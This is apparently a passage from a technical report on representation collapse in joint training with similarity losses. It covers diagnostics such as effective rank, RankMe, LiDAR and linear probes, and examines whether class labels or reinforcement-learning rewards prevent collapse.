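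Many real tasks fall between these cases. If colour and shape both reveal the label, the encoder can switch to shape. In a version of the model with two noisy copies of the same signal as inputs, one with the view variance of colour and the other with that of shape, the critical weight is 505, compared with 5 for colour alone. If only a few classes depend on colour, the task loss puts little pressure on the encoder to keep it. For example, if two of ten equally common species differ only in colour, a classifier that is blind to colour but otherwise perfect has to guess between those two, yet still reaches 90% accuracy. Its cross-entropy is only 0.14, because a fifth of the photos have a loss of ln 2 and the rest have none. Learning to tell the two species apart can therefore reduce the task loss by at most 0.14.

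The model shows only the harm from invariance because it assumes unlimited labelled data, with which the task loss would find the best weighting of each feature on its own. With few labels, a head can learn accidental patterns, such as a background colour that happens to go with one species in the training set. A similarity loss that removes background colour then improves accuracy on new photos. This fits the earlier regression result of Ziyin and colleagues, where losing an irrelevant feature helped. For a label that depends on colour alone, tuning λ only limits the damage, while not changing colour between views removes its cause.

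## How can collapse be detected while training is under way?

The loss curve is a poor way to detect collapse, because a collapsing encoder has a very low similarity loss. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, trained SimSiam on ImageNet with and without its stop-gradient. Without it, the loss quickly reached its minimum of −1, and a linear classifier on the learned features got 0.1% of images right, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Accuracy with the stop-gradient was 67.7%.

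In joint training, the total loss can also fall while the task loss rises. Suppose λ is 10, and over a few epochs the animal classifier's similarity loss falls from 0.10 to 0.02 while its cross-entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.80. The total falls from 1.50 to 1.00, but accuracy probably gets worse. Plotting the two losses separately shows the rise in cross-entropy.

Comparing similarity losses between runs doesn't help much either, because each encoder sets the scale of its own prediction error. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) warns against this comparison for its own runs, where the lowest prediction loss did not consistently coincide with the best planning.

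Near-chance accuracy can result from collapse or from training that fails to converge. When Chen and He froze SimSiam's predictor at its random starting weights, accuracy was 1.5%, but the loss stayed high because training had failed to converge. Telling these failures apart requires measuring the representations themselves, preferably at the encoder's output and on a fixed set of held-out inputs. A projector's output can collapse while the encoder keeps useful information, as in the unprotected run of Hua and colleagues.

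### Standard deviation and cosine

The simplest check is the standard deviation of each dimension across inputs, after scaling every representation to length one. If a representation has d independent, zero-mean normal components of equal variance, its length is about √d times their standard deviation, so each component of the scaled vector has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For 512 dimensions that is 0.044. In SimSiam, the standard deviation stayed near 1/√d with the stop-gradient and dropped to zero without it. The unscaled standard deviation is worth logging too, because representations can shrink towards zero without changing the angles between them, and the scaled check would miss this.

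Mean pairwise cosine is the average cosine between the representations of different inputs. For unit vectors in d dimensions, it equals the squared length of their mean, and the variances of all dimensions add up to 1 minus the mean cosine. The average variance per dimension is therefore (1 − mean cosine)/d, so either measurement can be calculated from the other. In 512 dimensions, a mean cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a typical standard deviation of 0.014, about a third of the reference value.

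Mean cosine and per-dimension standard deviation both miss dimensional collapse. Suppose half the photos map to a d-dimensional vector u whose entries all equal 1/√d, and the other half map to −u. The mean cosine is 0 and every dimension has a standard deviation of exactly 1/√d, yet the representation varies along only one direction. Li and colleagues criticise the per-dimension check for this reason.

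Cosine similarities can also raise false alarms, because a large component common to all inputs increases every cosine without erasing the differences between inputs. Subtracting the mean representation before computing cosines removes this component. *Pretraining the Vision Transformer Using Self-Supervised Methods* (Goulão and Oliveira, 2022) compared four standard methods on Atari game frames. The encoder trained with MoCo, a contrastive method, produced very similar representations, with an unscaled standard deviation of 0.18, against 0.48 to 1.00 for the others. It still gave the best reinforcement learning score of the four.

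### The spectrum and effective rank

To see dimensional collapse, stack the representations of N inputs into a matrix, subtract the mean, and compute the singular values. Their squares, divided by N − 1, are the variances along the principal directions. A plot of the sorted values on a logarithmic scale shows how many directions have died. *Effective rank* condenses the plot into one number:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

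where pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i. If the variances are (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the shares are 0.77 and three times 0.077, the sum comes to 0.79, and the effective rank is e^0.79, or 2.21.

The best-known version is *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022). It computes the shares from singular values instead of variances, which gives weak directions more weight, and it doesn't subtract the mean. The collapse metric of Li and colleagues also uses singular values. It adds them up from largest to smallest, divides each running total by the overall sum, and averages the results. With many dimensions, it ranges from about 0.5 (all directions equal) to 1 (a single direction). The table assumes representations with mean zero.

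| Variances | Effective rank from variances | RankMe | Collapse metric of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.63 |
| (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 2.21 | 3.41 | 0.76 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, the two formulas give quite different effective ranks for the same representation. Both are in use, so a published value is hard to interpret without its formula.

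Effective rank ignores scale. Four equal variances give an effective rank of 4.00 even if each is only a millionth, so representations that shrink evenly towards a point keep their effective rank until rounding errors dominate. The standard deviation therefore needs to be logged too. Effective rank also cannot exceed the number of inputs, so a batch of 64 is too small to measure a 512-dimensional representation. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 inputs.

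### Does rank predict accuracy?

Li and colleagues tested their collapse metric on 22 SimSiam models. The similarity loss alone explained 6% of the variation in accuracy and the collapse metric alone explained 21%, but together they explained 95%. A low loss can come from either good features or collapse, and the collapse metric helps distinguish the two. The 95% comes from a line fitted to those same 22 models, so the relative weight of the two measures may not transfer to other models. No weighting is needed to rank two models if one has both a lower loss and less collapse.

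Garrido and colleagues trained 110 models with five self-supervised methods. When they chose settings by the highest RankMe score instead of by ImageNet labels, accuracy was less than half a percentage point lower on average. They advise comparing only runs of the same method, and they say high rank is necessary for good performance but not sufficient.

The following year Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, pointed out that a single linear layer can reshape the spectrum at will and that even a random network can have a high rank. Their metric tries to count only informative directions. Let Σ_b be the covariance of the average representations of different inputs, and Σ_w the covariance between views of the same input, plus a small constant on the diagonal. LiDAR is the effective rank of

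Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2)

computed from its eigenvalues. A direction counts for more if inputs differ along it by much more than views of one input do. For VICReg, a method that penalises low variance and correlated dimensions, the rank correlation with accuracy after 100 epochs was 0.92 for LiDAR and 0.32 for RankMe. For I-JEPA, an image JEPA, LiDAR led by 0.82 to 0.58 when the researchers varied one setting at a time, but only by 0.84 to 0.83 when they varied all settings at random. They also saw LiDAR correlate negatively with accuracy on VICReg's larger embeddings.

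LiDAR has a particular weakness in joint training because it counts whatever differs between views as noise, just as the similarity loss does. If the views show the same animal in different colours and the label is coat colour, LiDAR gives little weight to the direction needed to predict the label.

*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) evaluated 260 vision models on six datasets, and its results make rank look less reliable as a general score. Across all models, RankMe's correlation with accuracy was between 0.09 and 0.46. Within a single architecture family, the correlation was significant in 23 of 24 cases and often above 0.8. But when RankMe was divided by the number of dimensions, only one of those 24 correlations was significantly positive and eight were significantly negative. Much of RankMe's apparent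 success is therefore probably due to models with wider representations tending to be better. Width is fixed during a joint training run, so that part of the correlation doesn't help detect collapse.

*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) followed single runs over time, which is closer to monitoring. The images came from a simulator with three known factors, so a linear readout could measure at every checkpoint how much information about them was still recoverable from the encoder. The training objective, LeJEPA, combines a similarity loss with a penalty that pushes the outputs towards a normal distribution. In nine of ten runs the readout improved and then fell sharply, while the loss kept falling and RankMe rose. Standard change detectors missed most declines, and even the best combination of signal and detector, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs in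 only 9 of 26. The encoders were small, and with the penalty at its recommended weight only three of ten runs declined, so this failure may be rarer in practice. Still, the study clearly shows that useful information can become harder to read from an encoder with no sign of collapse in the rank.

Results from medical imaging are mixed on whether higher rank predicts better performance. *IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) found a strong correlation between effective rank and accuracy when varying method and batch size on 3D scans. In *Manekko* (2026), the 3D encoder with by far the highest normalised rank, 0.83, performed worse than three others. The results may differ because very small batches cause outright collapse in many methods, which rank does detect.

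A higher effective rank can help or hurt, even when no information is lost. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) gives an example where rescaling two directions changes their variances from (1.8, 0.2) to (1.2, 0.8) and raises the effective rank from 1.38 to 1.96. For a linear readout with a fixed penalty of 1 on its squared weights, the rescaling lowers the squared error from 0.69 to 0.31 if the label depends on the weaker direction, but raises it from 0.13 to 0.21 if the label depends on the stronger one.

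### Why rank needs a baseline

No single value of effective rank shows that training is healthy. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, trained JEPAs on images and on text. The image model trained stably with an effective rank of about 4.8 in 1,280 dimensions. The text model had a similar rank, 4.7, before it failed. Afterwards its rank was 1.6 on held-out text but around 500 on the training text, and they attribute the high training rank to memorised noise. The collapse would have looked like a large improvement if rank had been measured only on the training data.

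Classifiers often need few directions. Garrido and colleagues argue that a linear classifier's best training accuracy stops improving once the representation's rank exceeds the number of classes. In *Dense Feature Learning via Linear Structure Preservation in Medical Data* (2026), a network trained only on labels had an effective rank of 38, compared with 48 for contrastive learning and 52 for masked reconstruction. Ordinary fine-tuning can also reduce rank. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) reports that three of four encoders concentrated their variance in fewer directions when fine-tuned to detect Alzheimer's disease.

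A pretrained language model may already have most of its variance in a few directions before the similarity loss is added, so the relevant comparisons are its starting rank and its rank after the same fine-tuning at λ = 0. Rank is only a loose guide to quality in language models too. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) trained 108 small models and found that the effective rank of the output matrix, which turns representations into token scores, was "predictive but not deterministic" of performance.

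### Probes and gradients

Researchers developed RankMe and LiDAR for training without labels. Joint training has labels, so one can test the encoder more directly by freezing a copy of it, fitting a new linear classifier to its output, and measuring accuracy on held-out inputs. This *linear probe* distinguishes an encoder that has lost information from a task head that hasn't yet learned to use it. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training examples, is a faster substitute. On ImageNet, it took Li and colleagues about 10 minutes, compared with 16 hours for a full linear probe.

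A probe can detect only the loss of the information it tests for, and Almpanakis and Kreshuk note that a collapsed representation may still pass one particular probe. For the animal classifier, measuring accuracy for each species and probing separately for coat colour would reveal damage that would not show up in average accuracy. Rescaling the features to unit variance before probing also helps, because a penalised probe makes little use of directions with low variance. A falling score means that information has become harder to read, but Kakati stresses that this does not prove the information is gone.

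Computing the gradient cosine and the norm ratio R, both defined earlier, requires two backward passes through the encoder on the same batch, one for each loss. R shows which loss currently moves the encoder more, but neither number shows what information the encoder has already lost.

### A monitoring procedure

1. Train a baseline with λ = 0 and otherwise identical settings, ideally with several random seeds to show the normal variation.
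2. In both runs, log the two losses separately. At regular intervals, compute the standard deviation (scaled and unscaled), the singular values and the effective rank on the same few thousand held-out inputs.
3. Less often, fit new probes for the label and for any attribute that the views alter.
4. Average the gradient cosine and R over many batches, and use them only to interpret the other measurements.

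| Compared with the baseline | Complete collapse | Dimensional collapse | Gradient conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Near zero, scaled or unscaled | Often normal | Similar |
| Effective rank | Unreliable | Lower | Similar |
| New probes | Near chance | Worse for some classes or attributes | Similar |
| Gradient cosine | Unstable or undefined | Any value | Often negative |

If the rank is lower but every probe matches the baseline, the encoder has probably discarded only information the task doesn't need. If the probes get worse but the rank doesn't fall, as in Kakati's runs, the probes are better evidence than the rank.

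A run that appears completely collapsed may still be learning very slowly. One way to check is to copy the checkpoint, set λ to zero and continue training. In the earlier two-weight example with λ = 100, switching off the similarity loss at step 50,000 brings the task error down to 0.5 in about 1,000 more steps, compared with about 230,000 if it stays on.

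## Do class labels prevent collapse?

With fixed class labels, complete collapse leads to a high task loss, because a constant encoder gives the classifier no information about the input. Training can still fail to find a good classifier. One of the clearest early reports of this failure comes from semi-supervised learning, where only some training examples have labels.

### The Π-model and its slow start

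Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained image classifiers with a method they call the Π-model. It passes each image through the network twice, with different random augmentation and different dropout (randomly switching off units), and penalises any difference between the two sets of predicted class probabilities, z and z̃. For a batch B and C classes, the loss is

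L = −(1/|B|) Σ_labelled log zᵢ[yᵢ] + λ(t) · (1/(C|B|)) Σ_all ‖zᵢ − z̃ᵢ‖²

The similarity loss here compares final predictions, so collapse means that every image gets the same class probabilities. The formula sums the label loss over the labelled images but divides it by the size of the whole batch. With labels for 4,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the label loss therefore has 8% of the weight it would have if every image were labelled.

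Laine and Aila start λ at zero and raise it along a Gaussian curve over the first 80 epochs, so the labels dominate early training. They found a slow ramp-up very important, because otherwise the network easily gets stuck in a "degenerate solution where no meaningful classification of the data is obtained".

A one-parameter example suggests why the order matters. It has two equally common classes, s = +1 and s = −1, and each view is x = s + n, where n is +0.5 or −0.5 at random. The classifier gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−ax)), so the parameter a sets how strongly the prediction responds to the input. At a = 0, every prediction is 50%. The table uses the Π-model's loss with λ = 10.

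| Response a | Cross-entropy | Similarity loss | Total, all labelled | Total, 8% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.055 |
| 0.06 | 0.664 | 0.0001 | 0.665 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.481 | 0.0068 | 0.550 | 0.107 |
| 1.6 | 0.229 | 0.0257 | 0.486 | 0.276 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.0028 | 0.068 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.00002 | 0.004 | 0.0005 |

The similarity loss is zero for a constant classifier and almost zero for a very confident one, whose predictions hardly change between views. It peaks in between, where the classifier is learning but still unsure. If every image has a label, the total loss falls continuously from a = 0 to a = 10. If only 8% have labels, the total loss has a local minimum near a = 0.06, where the classifier gives the right class a probability of 51% or 52%, and training that starts near a = 0 stops there. If λ is zero at first, a can grow past 1.6 using the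 labels alone, and from then on both losses fall as the classifier becomes more confident.

Even the trapped classifier in this example gives the correct class a slightly higher probability, so its accuracy would be perfect. A deep network could easily lose such a small difference because it has dropout noise and many competing features.

When the method works, it can reduce error substantially. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Laine and Aila report an error of 34.85% for training on the labels alone and 12.36% for the Π-model, both with augmentation. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, error with 500 labels fell from 31.59% to 6.65%. With all CIFAR-10 labels, it fell only from 6.05% to 5.56%. So the similarity loss helped most when labels were scarce, which is also when the trap in the example above arises.

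### A suspected case in molecules

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular Property Prediction by Semantic-Invariant Contrastive Learning*, warn against letting an auxiliary similarity loss become too dominant. Their model makes each view of a molecule by cutting one of its single bonds, and a graph network encodes the view. The auxiliary loss is the average of (cosine − 1)² over all pairs of views of the same molecule. During pretraining on 200,000 unlabelled molecules, they add this loss, with a weight λ (their γ), to a contrastive loss that trains the network to distinguish molecules. They then fine-tune the network on labelled data.

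They pretrained with four weights and tested on four tasks: predicting whether a compound crosses the blood–brain barrier (BBBP), its clinical toxicity (ClinTox), its solubility in water (ESOL) and its energy of dissolving (FreeSolv). Higher scores are better for the first two tasks, and lower scores are better for the others.

| λ | BBBP | ClinTox | ESOL | FreeSolv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.906 ± 0.009 | 0.880 ± 0.030 | 0.662 ± 0.051 | 1.138 ± 0.092 |
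| 0.005 | 0.927 ± 0.008 | 0.912 ± 0.012 | 0.667 ± 0.024 | 1.148 ± 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.948 ± 0.003 | 0.957 ± 0.011 | 0.626 ± 0.008 | 1.094 ± 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 0.890 ± 0.023 | 0.916 ± 0.008 | 0.734 ± 0.028 | 1.151 ± 0.098 |

A similarity loss weight of 0.01 was best on all four tasks. At 0.1, the model did worse than with no similarity loss on three of them, but the ranges overlap in each case. The drop from 0.01 to 0.1 is clearer.

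Zhang and colleagues suspected collapse but did not measure it. In the collapse they describe, different views of a molecule get exactly the same vector, which minimizes the auxiliary loss. The encoder would stop distinguishing molecules only if different molecules also got the same vector, and the contrastive loss penalizes that. Labels are not used until fine-tuning. The sweep is therefore weak evidence about whether labels protect an encoder from collapse, though it is good evidence that a tenfold change in a loss's weight can turn it from helpful to harmful.

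### When the class targets can move

Labelling every image is not enough if the class targets can move, as in the experiments of Yao and colleagues described earlier. Their loss is

L = Σ ‖f(x) − g(y)‖²

where f(x) is the embedding of image x and g(y) is the trainable vector for its class. If f and g both output the same constant, the loss is zero. The labels determine which images share a target, but nothing in the loss requires the targets to differ.

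The experiment used no weight decay, so decay cannot explain why accuracy rose and then declined. At first the loss fell much faster than the smallest distance between any two class vectors. Later both fell at the same proportional rate, which means the loss was by then improving mainly because the classes were merging.

A short calculation in their simplified model shows why a small fraction r of "frustrated" examples, which all classes attract at once, is enough. When everything has stopped moving, the clean examples of class i sit on its vector vᵢ, the frustrated ones sit at the mean v̄ of all class vectors, and each class vector sits at the average of its examples. Hence

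vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + r·v̄

which gives r(vᵢ − v̄) = 0. For any r above zero, all class vectors end up at the same point. With only one frustrated example in a thousand, though, merging is so slow that most training runs would stop well before it.

With r = 0, the classes stay apart only because they stop moving once the loss is zero. Each class ends at the average of the starting positions of its N examples and its class vector. If those positions are independent random draws with equal variance, the final spread between classes is 1/√(N + 1) of the original, or about 3% for N = 1,000.

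**Fixed one-hot labels would remove this particular collapse**, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. A one-hot label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Ambiguous images would still fit badly, but they could not move the other images' targets closer together, because training doesn't change the labels. An ordinary task head does have a trainable weight vector for each class, but cross-entropy compares the classes' scores with each other, so merging those vectors raises the loss to that of guessing.

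The model's explanation of the image experiments is plausible but not proven, because Yao and colleagues varied the share of ambiguous examples only in a linear *teacher–student* model, where one fixed rule generates the labels and a second model learns them. With more corrupted examples, the loss fell faster late in training, at roughly the predicted rate. But it also kept falling when no examples were corrupted. Multiplying the encoder's output and the class vectors by k multiplies the loss by k², so when the loss cannot reach zero, shrinking both reduces it without changing the classification. A shrinking distance between class vectors could therefore mean that classes are merging or only that everything is getting smaller. The falling accuracy on real images is better evidence that classes merged.

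### What a stop-gradient changes in that model

Yao and colleagues then added a linear layer W that predicts the class vector from the image embedding and vice versa, with a stop-gradient on each target. On MNIST, accuracy settled at a high level over 200 epochs, and the smallest distance between classes levelled off. Without the stop-gradient, the same architecture learned and then collapsed.

The difference is visible along a single direction in which W multiplies by ω. Let δu be how far the average clean embedding of one class lies from the mean over classes, and δv the same for its class vector. With the stop-gradient, both stop moving when

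ω·δu = δv and ω·δv = (1 − r)·δu

These are compatible with separate classes if ω² = 1 − r. For r = 5%, that means ω ≈ 0.975. Without the stop-gradient, the conditions become

(1 + ω²)·δu = 2ω·δv and (1 + ω²)·δv = 2ω(1 − r)·δu

The classes could then be separate only if (2ω/(1 + ω²))² = 1/(1 − r). The left side is at most 1 and the right side exceeds 1 when r is positive, so the only solution is δu = δv = 0.

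In simulations with the stop-gradient, the eigenvalues of W² clustered near 1 − r and 1, with some near zero. The classes stay apart along the directions with eigenvalue 1 − r but merge along those with eigenvalue 1, so the protection against collapse is partial. In the teacher–student model, accuracy approached 1 − r, the best possible when a fraction r of the examples is corrupted. These results show that uncollapsed resting points exist, but not that training always reaches one. Yao and colleagues note that random gradient noise can still occasionally cause collapse in a long run.

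### When labels only choose the pairs

Labels can also enter training without any classification loss. Oh and Lee (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Supervision in Asymmetric Non-Contrastive Learning*, built supervised versions of SimSiam and of BYOL, a related method whose targets come from a moving-average copy of the encoder. Their loss is

L = α · L_self + (1 − α) · L_sup

The first term pulls the representations of two views of an image together, as usual. The second pulls an image's representation towards the average representation of other images from its class. The representations being averaged come from a *target pool*, which in the main experiments is a queue of 8,192 stored outputs. Neither term pushes representations apart, so a constant encoder would again minimize both.

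On CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes, Oh and Lee trained with and without the pool and the moving average, with every image labelled in all four runs. With neither, training collapsed and a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 1.00%, which is chance. The pool alone gave 73.92%, the moving average alone 73.32%, and both together 74.55%. They hypothesize that the target must change differently from the representation trained to match it, which both the pool (a queue of older outputs) and the moving average (a slowly updated copy of the network) achieve. The test covers one network on one dataset, but it shows that training can collapse completely even when every image is labelled, if the labels only determine which representations are pulled together.

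This seems to conflict with the result on stop-gradients above, since the collapsed run was a variant of SimSiam, which has a stop-gradient and a predictor. Both results can hold because the settings differ. Yao and colleagues analyze separate trainable class vectors and find the stationary points, whereas here every target is an output of the encoder itself and training has to reach a good solution.

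When training works, the labels change which distinctions the features retain. Oh and Lee show in a linear analysis that the best predictor scales down the variation within each class by the factor α. They then trained the SimSiam variant on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, and tested its frozen features on ImageNet-100 and on CUB-200, a set of 200 bird species.

| α | Share of variance within classes | Accuracy, ImageNet-100 | Accuracy, bird species |
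|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (labels choose all pairs) | 7.0% | 85.92% | 41.46% |
| 0.2 | 5.7% | 86.85% | 42.07% |
| 0.5 | 10.8% | 87.31% | 43.48% |
| 0.8 | 51.6% | 86.65% | 42.16% |
| 1 (no labels) | 74.5% | 82.15% | 36.10% |

Labels helped in every row, including on birds that the encoder had not been trained to tell apart. The mixture at α = 0.5 was best on both tests, probably because it kept some variation within classes. For the animal classifier, labels for ten species don't train the encoder to preserve differences between breeds, so high accuracy on species is little evidence that the encoder could be reused for breeds.

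### Joint training against pretraining

The benchmark by Munia and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is the broadest comparison of joint training with separate pretraining. It covers eleven datasets, with labels for 10% to 100% of the training data. Four of its eight methods are new to this report. *Colorization* predicts an image's colours from a grey version, *Rotation* predicts how far an image has been turned, *MAE* reconstructs hidden patches, and *DINO* trains a network to match the output of a moving-average copy of itself.

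| Task and measure | Method | Labels | Joint training | Pretraining first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | Colorization | 100% | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | SimCLR | 100% | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | SimCLR | 10% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Chest X-ray segmentation, overlap | Colorization | 10% | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-ray segmentation, overlap | Rotation | 100% | 0.59 | 0.92 |
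| Image quality, rank correlation | MAE | 100% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Image quality, rank correlation | DINO | 100% | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Image quality, rank correlation | DINO | 10% | 0.23 | 0.82 |

Joint training won with all eight methods on CIFAR-10 when every label was available. But the comparison favored joint training, because the pretrained encoder was frozen and the labels could train only a linear layer on top of it. A large part of the gap between 0.91 and 0.51 may come from training an encoder on 50,000 labels. The benchmark does not include a run on the labels alone, which would have settled this.

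Joint training with DINO did far worse than pretraining on the image-quality task, even though the pretrained encoder was frozen there too. In object detection, where the whole detector was fine-tuned, the two approaches were nearly equal, differing by less than 0.005 in average precision for most methods. Joint training was also much faster in detection, taking 4.3 hours instead of 21.3 for DINO with 10% of the labels.

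Munia and colleagues did not measure whether the bad joint runs had collapsed, and the Rotation result is a reason not to assume they had. A constant encoder cannot predict how far an image has been turned, so a rotation loss doesn't favour collapse. Yet joint training with Rotation scored 0.59 on chest X-rays, about as badly as the 0.63 for Barlow Twins mentioned earlier. Two losses can evidently interfere badly even when neither has a constant solution.

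On skin lesions, joint training with Barlow Twins scored an accuracy of 0.5000 and an F1 of 0.4451 (F1 combines precision and recall) with 100%, 50% and 20% of the labels. Joint training with BYOL got the same two scores with 100%. Identical scores from separate runs suggest that the classifiers gave every image the same label, and the values are consistent with this. If a classifier puts every image into the larger of two classes, and both measures are averaged over the classes, accuracy is 0.5 and F1 is p/(1 + p), where p is the larger class's share of the test set. An F1 of 0.4451 then requires p = 0.802, which would be 304 of the 379 test images.

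So these classifiers had probably stopped distinguishing between images, but their encoders may not have collapsed. MAE got the same two scores in its joint run with 20% labels, even though a constant encoder cannot satisfy its reconstruction loss. On a dataset with four times as many images in one class as in the other, a head can predict the larger class for every image while the representation still varies. Training a new linear probe on each encoder would show whether the encoder had collapsed or only the head.

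### Few labels and wrong labels

Class labels prevent collapse only on the inputs that have them. A sufficiently flexible network could memorise 4,000 labelled images, classify them correctly in every view, and give all other images the same representation. Both losses would then be close to their minimum, but the network would be useless on new images. Real networks rarely do this, because images that look alike tend to get similar representations and what a network learns from labelled images carries over to the rest. But the joint loss does not rule out this solution, which is a good reason to measure collapse on held-out inputs, as recommended earlier.

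Experiments do not show a simple rule for how many labels are enough. Munia and colleagues conclude that joint training does particularly well with few labels, but the results are mixed. On a terrain-mapping task with BYOL, joint training's advantage in mean overlap grew from 0.03 with all labels to 0.09 with 10% of them. With CLIP, a contrastive method that matches images to text, joint training on CIFAR-10 beat pretraining when all labels were used (92.75% to 91.65%) but lost with 10% (89.03% to 91.45%). In skin-lesion segmentation with Barlow Twins, its deficit grew from 0.02 to 0.12 with fewer labels.

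Wrong labels make the task loss less able to prevent collapse. In the earlier two-weight model, replacing a fraction r of the targets with random ones multiplies the average link between input and target by 1 − r. The critical similarity weight depends on the square of that link, so it is multiplied by (1 − r)². If half the labels are random, the critical weight falls to a quarter of its original value. If labels are also missing and the loss divides by the whole batch, the critical weight is multiplied by q² as well.

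A similarity loss can still be very useful when labels are noisy. Laine and Aila tested this by randomising part of the SVHN labels and training with a second method, *temporal ensembling*, which replaces the second pass through the network with a running average of its earlier predictions for the same image. Ordinary supervised training lost accuracy even when a small share of the labels was random. Temporal ensembling was almost unaffected when half the labels were random, and its accuracy stayed above 90% when 80% were. Even at 80%, the correct digit is the most common label. If the random labels are spread evenly over ten digits, about 28% of the images of a given digit carry the right label and 8% carry each wrong one. Averaged predictions can recover this most common label, while a network trained on labels alone can memorise the errors.

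The effect of noise therefore depends heavily on whether the targets are fixed. With 5% random labels, the critical weight in the two-weight model falls by only about 10%. If the class vectors are trainable and only attract, as in Yao and colleagues' model without a stop-gradient, a similar share of bad examples eventually merges every class.

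## Do rewards and value estimates prevent collapse?

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent such as a game player or a robot controller acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards instead of labels. It tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. Many agents learn a *value function*, which estimates the return from the current situation. They do this by moving each estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next situation.

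The squared gap between an estimate and that target is the *temporal-difference loss* (TD loss), and it serves as the task loss here. Agents often add a similarity loss whose two views are consecutive moments. The encoder f represents the current observation o, a *latent model* g predicts the next representation from that and the action a, and the loss measures the error:

L_sim = E‖g(f(o), a) − f(o′)‖²

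This is called *self-prediction*, and g is the predictor. In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023) note the usual defect, that a constant encoder makes every prediction perfect.

An early example, *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), trained an encoder to predict rewards and its own next representation. Adding these two losses to an Atari agent improved its scores considerably. SPR (2020), EfficientZero (2021), TD-MPC (2022) and TD-MPC2 (2024) also used self-prediction. The table follows the classification in *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) and, for TD-MPC2, the description in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

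| System | Separate reward prediction? | Target for the next representation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMDP | Yes | Online (gradients flow through it) |
| SPR | No | Moving average |
| EfficientZero | Yes | Current encoder with a stop-gradient |
| TD-MPC | Yes | Moving average |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | Stop-gradient |

All the systems after DeepMDP block the gradient through the target, so their designers evidently did not rely on rewards alone to prevent collapse.

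### Why sparse rewards are a weak counterweight

Before an agent has found its first reward, a value estimate of zero for every state fits all its experience. A constant encoder then minimizes both the task loss and the similarity loss, so nothing in the data prevents collapse.

Rare rewards do little to prevent collapse. Suppose a robot circles a track of 1,000 positions and receives a reward of 1 at one of them, with γ = 0.99. The true value is about 1 just before the reward and less than 0.01 half a lap away. With a constant encoder, the robot has a single value estimate for the whole track, and TD learning settles on 0.1 (the average reward of 0.001 divided by 1 − γ). The TD loss is only 0.001, although the average squared error of the value estimates is 0.040. The TD loss is forty times smaller because it compares each estimate with a target built from another estimate, and both are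 wrong in the same way.

In this example, leaving the collapsed state can lower the TD loss by at most 0.001. The two-weight model from earlier gives a similar result if its head predicts the reward. The target's variance is then 0.001 instead of 1, so at the same settings the critical similarity weight falls from 10 to 0.01.

Developers can compensate by giving the reward loss more weight. *Temporal Predictive Coding For Model-Based Planning In Latent Space* (2021) uses reward weights of 1,000 for two control tasks and 100 for four others, with distracting video backgrounds. The training objective has several other terms, and the paper reports in a footnote that larger weights on one of them lead to representation collapse. The reward loss evidently did not prevent collapse when that weight was too large.

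### Tests in simulated robots and grid worlds

Ni and colleagues built a deliberately simple algorithm to isolate the effect of self-prediction. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw stored transitions, each with an observation (or a history of observations), an action, a reward and the next observation.
2. Compute the loss of an ordinary reinforcement learning method.
3. Compute the squared error of the predicted next representation.
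4. Update the encoder, the latent model and the agent's other networks on the sum of the two losses, with weight λ on the second.

The algorithm needs no separate reward prediction. Ni and colleagues prove that if the value estimates Q are optimal and the representation z predicts its own successor z′, the expected reward follows by subtraction:

reward = Q(z, a) − γ · E[max Q(z′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. They compared three targets: an online target, a *detached* one (the current encoder with a stop-gradient) and a moving average (EMA).

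The first tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to move simulated bodies. Observations in the four tasks had between 17 and 376 numbers, and the representation had 50 dimensions. The encoder started with full rank, and the researchers tracked the rank of its outputs on batches of 512 inputs. With online targets, returns fell in every task and the rank dropped far below 50, especially in tasks with larger observations. With detached and EMA targets, the rank dropped less and returns were higher. Replacing the squared error with a loss between probability distributions gave the same pattern, though the rank dropped less.

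This is good evidence that the task loss can fail to protect a representation even when rewards are frequent, since these agents receive a reward at every step. Matrix rank is also a lenient measure because, unlike effective rank, it counts every direction with variation above a small numerical tolerance. A low value therefore means that some directions have practically disappeared. The experiment doesn't show that the lost rank caused the lower returns, because changing the target changes the whole course of training.

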